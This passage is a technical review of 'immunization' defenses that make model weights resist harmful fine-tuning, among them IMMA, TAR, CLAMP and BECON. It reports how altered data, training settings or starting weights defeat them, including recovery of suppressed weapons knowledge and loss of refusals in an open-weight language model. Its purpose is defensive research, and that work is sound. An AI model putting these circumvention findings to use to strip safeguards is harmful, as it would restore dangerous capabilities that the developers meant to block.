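GIFT and MIMA reduce the damage without explaining when a model can be hard to fine-tune on one task and easy to fine-tune on another. Zheng and colleagues studied this in a much simpler setting. Their model is a single matrix $\theta$ that turns inputs into features. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and uses gradient descent to train a linear classifier on those features. Zheng and colleagues call the model immunized if it meets three conditions:

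1. Learning the harmful task is much harder from the model's features than from the raw inputs.
2. Learning the harmless task is no harder from the features than from the raw inputs.
3. The model still performs about as well on the harmless task.

"Harder" here means a higher condition number for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The condition number $\kappa$ is the Hessian's largest singular value divided by its smallest, or roughly the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the steepest direction, and these make little progress along the shallowest. If $w_t$ is the classifier after $t$ steps and $w^\star$ is the best one, then

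$$\lVert w_t - w^\star \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^\star \rVert^2$$

Cutting this bound on the squared error a hundredfold takes about 44 steps when the condition number is 10 and 459 when it is 100.

Selectivity is difficult because both tasks use the same $\theta$. The Hessian for each task is $\theta^\top K \theta$, where $K$ is the covariance matrix of that task's data, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The defender can slow learning by using $\theta$ to stretch some directions and shrink others. If the harmful and harmless data have the same principal directions, in the same order of importance, this changes both Hessians together. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no $\theta$ can then maximize the harmful task's condition number while minimizing the harmless task's.

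That rules out ideal selectivity, though some selectivity may remain. Suppose the two tasks share two directions, and $K$ is 4 and 1 along them for the harmful data and 9 and 1 for the harmless data. Shrinking the first direction to a sixth of its length raises the harmful task's condition number from 4 to 9 and lowers the harmless task's from 9 to 4. But the harmful task's condition number can't exceed 2.25 times the harmless task's, so raising it to 100 would push the harmless task's to at least 44. If something similar holds for image models, it should be easier to block fine-tuning on parachutes without harming fine-tuning on churches than to block it on one painter's style without harming it on similar painters' styles.

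To train an immunized model, Zheng and colleagues add two terms to the ordinary loss, one that raises the harmful task's condition number and one that lowers the harmless task's. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, treating recognizing one digit as the harmful task and recognizing another as the harmless one. Their method succeeded on all 90 ordered pairs, while an IMMA baseline succeeded on one. On average, the baseline made both tasks harder, multiplying the harmful task's condition number by 4.5 and the harmless task's by 2.8.

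This baseline was IMMA adapted to linear classifiers, not the original method for image generators. Zheng and colleagues also judged success by condition numbers, which their own method directly controls. The result gives reason to doubt IMMA's selectivity, but it can't show how often the original method fails on images.

The same researchers then tested two larger image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and treated recognizing car models as the harmful task. Their method slowed learning of that task in both classifiers. ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% in the ResNet18 and rose from 81.8% to 82.8% in the vision transformer. So nonlinear models can sometimes stay useful, although the theory doesn't cover them.

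A high condition number also may not slow an attacker enough. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that harmful fine-tuning can still reduce the loss quickly if the gradients near the released weights are large. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$ has a condition number of 100. Starting from $a = b = 1$, one gradient step of size 0.01 brings $a$ to zero and removes 99% of the loss, even though $b$ has barely moved. An attacker who only needs a good enough model could stop there. The paper's method, BECON, is therefore also designed to place the released weights on a plateau, where the harmful task's gradients are small.

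## Whether the protection survives a different attacker

Nearly all the results so far come from attackers who fine-tune in much the same way as IMMA's simulated attacker. Real attackers choose their own data and methods, and nobody can stop them from editing the weights before they fine-tune. A defense for open-weight models therefore needs tamper resistance, which means that a safeguard built into the model's weights survives deliberate changes to them.

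### What tamper resistance demands

Li and colleagues set three requirements for an immunized model. It should do its ordinary work as well as the original model. Attackers should be unable to make it useful for harmful purposes by any feasible kind of fine-tuning. Everyone else should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless purposes, ideally with results as good as the original would give.

The word "any" makes resistance to harmful fine-tuning very hard to verify, because researchers can try only some attacks, and a model that withstands them all might still fail against another. The word "feasible" narrows the task a little. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, exclude attackers who could use a significant fraction of the computing power used for the original training, since such attackers could train their own model without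 safeguards.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, had already set similar conditions for language models:

1. Resistance: harmful fine-tuning does not push the model past a level of harmfulness that the defender has chosen.
2. Stability: the model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it did before immunization.
3. Generalization: the resistance also holds against harmful data that the defender did not use.
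4. Trainability: the model learns new harmless tasks in about as many steps as the original would.

Resistance can be strong or weak. Strong resistance means that

$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ is the immunized model after $t$ steps of training on the harmful data $D_{\text{harmful}}$, $f$ measures how harmful it has become, and $\phi$ is the most harm the defender will accept. Under weak resistance, the model may eventually pass $\phi$, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.

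The two lists mostly agree. The 2024 paper makes trainability optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But it warns that people with harmless projects would have a reason to undo the defense if it blocked them too. It also considers only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues include anything else the attacker might do to the weights. By either standard, IMMA has a problem with ordinary usefulness, because its immunized models lost 21 points of accuracy on other objects.

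### How language-model developers rehearse attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a close counterpart to IMMA called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Like IMMA after concept erasure, TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and tries to make it last. The safeguard either suppresses knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or makes the model refuse harmful requests. TAR then trains the weights $\theta$ to solve

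$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard fails after simulated attacks $a$, drawn from a set $P$, are applied to the current weights. The second keeps the model good at predicting harmless text and keeps its internal activations on that text close to what they were before this training. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

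IMMA has no counterpart to the second term. It simulates one fine-tuning method, one step per round, while TAR's simulated attacks for weapons knowledge each run for 64 steps and draw on several kinds of data. To simplify the calculation, both methods ignore how a change in the starting weights would have altered the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found a problem with maximizing the attacker's loss, as IMMA does. Their language model learned to make that loss very high for the attacker's first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly. To suppress weapons knowledge, they instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word after an attack, which eventually held back the simulated attacker for its whole run. IMMA's simulated attacker never takes many uninterrupted steps, so IMMA's training might not reveal a similar drop in loss.

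TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The test questions were multiple choice, and guessing would score 25%.

| Field | Weapons-related questions, original model (%) | Weapons-related questions, TAR after attacks (%) | Other questions, original model (%) | Other questions, TAR before attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
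| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

For biology, the best of the other methods tested let the score recover to 61.3%. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded 63.9% of the time on the protected model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varied against methods such as LoRA and against some training settings they had not rehearsed.

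In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later searched for the most damaging settings of nine attacks and found no defense that withstood them all while keeping the model useful. The published TAR model lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that gap to answers in the wrong format.

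They tested only defenses that make a model refuse. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the suppression of biological knowledge, where TAR had done better. Under one training setting, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps. Under the other four, it recovered from 29% to between 61% and 64% within an average of 66 to 126 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes another approach, keeping hazardous text out of the original training data, but that is much harder to do for an image model that has already learned an artist's style.

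### IMMA against another fine-tuning method

Zheng and Yeh tested whether IMMA's protection against one fine-tuning method also works against another. They immunized a model against DreamBooth and attacked it with Textual Inversion, then did the reverse. In both cases, the example images show that the model failed to learn the target.

The second result is better evidence of transfer, because DreamBooth can retrain the layers that IMMA altered and Textual Inversion can't. But Zheng and Yeh give only sample images for this experiment, with no SGR or success rate. They also don't report whether protection against either method also works against LoRA.

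### Changing the data, the training settings or the starting weights

Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech published a much broader test of four immunization methods in November 2026. They tested IMMA and its multi-concept successor MIMA on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the condition-number method on an image classifier, and a newer method called CLAMP on both kinds of model.

The test of IMMA erased the styles of five artists (Van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan) and used LoRA to bring them back. When the attacker matched the one IMMA simulated, SGR was 17.6% to 23.6%, so a faulty copy of IMMA can't explain the later failures.

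The researchers then changed the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights, and each time made the same change when attacking the model without immunization. The table gives one example of each kind of change and the range across all five artists for the strongest version.

| What the attacker changed | Example | SGR with matched attacker (%) | SGR after the change (%) | Range after the change, five artists (%) |
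|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (several changes combined) | Kelly McKernan | 23.57 | −1.53 | −1.53 to 12.91 |
| Training settings | Thomas Kinkade | 18.43 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 5.09 |
| Starting weights | Thomas Kinkade | 18.43 | 4.81 | 4.81 to 12.91 |

Li and colleagues took the negative value for McKernan to mean that the immunized model was more vulnerable than the original. But the standard deviation across repeated runs was 1.57, so it is safer to conclude that almost no protection remained. For the other four artists, the combined data changes left an SGR of 6% to 13%. Changing the training settings weakened the protection most consistently, leaving an SGR of about 5% or less for every artist. An attacker could make some of the data changes without knowing how the defense works.

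MIMA did worse. Its average SGR across four groups of two or three artists fell from 20.77% against the matched attacker to −5.30% after a change in training settings. After the change, it was negative in all four groups, and the immunized model ended up closer to every artist's style than the model without immunization did.

SGR can fall without the attacker gaining anything. Suppose the unprotected model reaches a similarity of 0.70 and the immunized one 0.56, for an SGR of 20%. If a change in the attack lowers the unprotected model's similarity to 0.60 and leaves the immunized model's unchanged, SGR drops to about 7%, but the attacker's pictures from the immunized model are no better than before. Li and colleagues therefore also reported the similarities themselves. When they changed the training settings, the immunized model's similarity rose by 0.04 to 0.21 for every artist under both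 IMMA and CLAMP, while the unprotected model's barely changed. Changing the starting weights also raised the immunized model's similarity in every case, though sometimes only slightly. For one of the data changes, they compared each similarity score separately, and the immunized model's score improved in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Two other experiments tested whether the defender could prepare for a different attacker. The first gave IMMA more varied training data in anticipation of a change in the attacker's data. SGR stayed between 15% and 22% against the matched attacker, but it still fell to between 4% and 13% when the data changed. The second immunized the model using the attacker's new training settings. SGR averaged 6.0% across the five artists, compared with 6.8% when the defender had not anticipated the change.

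IMMA failed even when it simulated the attacker's actual settings, so the researchers' explanation that immunization overfits to the simulated attacker seems incomplete. If mismatch were the only problem, simulating the right settings should have restored much of the protection. Some attacks may be too strong for IMMA even when the defender knows about them.

The defender's own data can also be a weak point. Li and colleagues used the condition-number method to immunize a classifier against recognizing vehicles, with either real or generated photographs, and then attacked it with real ones. On one vehicle dataset, SGR was 35.6% with real photographs and 6.5% with generated ones. Although the method and type of model differ from IMMA's, the result raises doubts about using the original model to generate the immunization pictures, which is one of IMMA's conveniences.

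The evaluation covers only part of what Zheng and Yeh claimed for IMMA. It tests whether LoRA can restore an erased artistic style in one fairly old image generator, but does not test IMMA on nudity or personalization. Li and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pictures, so it is hard to say at what SGR an imitation becomes good enough to use. They also did not test GIFT, which gives up some protection to preserve safe concepts.

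### What newer defenses try instead

CLAMP, which Najibul Haque Sarker and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is designed to keep working through thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to Li and colleagues, it does so by making harmful fine-tuning "contractive". In mathematics, a process is contractive if each step brings different paths closer together. This is presumably meant to keep a long training run from moving the model far toward the harmful task.

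Against the matched attacker, CLAMP protected three of the five artists much better than IMMA did, with an SGR of up to 40%. In some cases it also kept more of its protection when the attacker changed. For McKernan, SGR fell from 37.2% to 31.9% after the combined data changes and to 16.9% after the change in starting weights. But for Kilian Eng, it fell from 21.5% to 1.2% after the change in training settings.

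CLAMP lost far more of its protection on language models. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, three protected models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of test requests. With altered fine-tuning data, the rate rose to 60–82%. The altered data also made harmful fine-tuning more effective on unprotected models, but CLAMP's advantage over them largely disappeared. Chris Thomas, one of CLAMP's developers, also co-wrote the evaluation, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain these results.

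Defenses that work by slowing the attacker down may face a more general limit. Rosati and colleagues (2026) consider three ways to slow training. A defender could trap it in a bad solution, start it far from a good one, or give the loss such high curvature that training has to take tiny steps. They think the first two are unpromising because bad solutions that training can't escape are rare and hard to find, and a large pretrained model usually starts close to a good solution for a new task. Their method, SpecDef, therefore increases the curvature while leaving the model's outputs unchanged.

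They then prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of such defenses, including SpecDef, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They still consider slowing training useful when nobody is trying to defeat the defense. One such case is a hobbyist's harmless fine-tuning that would otherwise bring back an erased face, though neither Zheng and Yeh nor Li and colleagues tested IMMA on it.

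A steep loss can also let an attacker make fast progress despite a high condition number, which is the weakness that BECON, from November 2026, addresses. For a small step of length $\rho$ in the steepest downhill direction, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* approximates the new value of the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta) - \rho \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert_2$$

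With $\rho = 0.1$, one step lowers the loss by about 0.2 if the gradient has length 2, but by only 0.02 if it has length 0.2. BECON therefore trains the model so that a simulated harmful step lowers the loss only a little, and also tries to raise the condition number. IMMA trains for a high loss after the simulated step, even if the slope there is steep and the attacker's next steps can lower the loss quickly.

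BECON's developers report that it makes models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, including when training settings vary, and preserves most of their usefulness. They tested it on language models, so their results don't show whether a plateau would protect an image generator. The slope and the condition number also depend on the attacker's starting weights, and Li and colleagues weakened IMMA and CLAMP by changing those weights.
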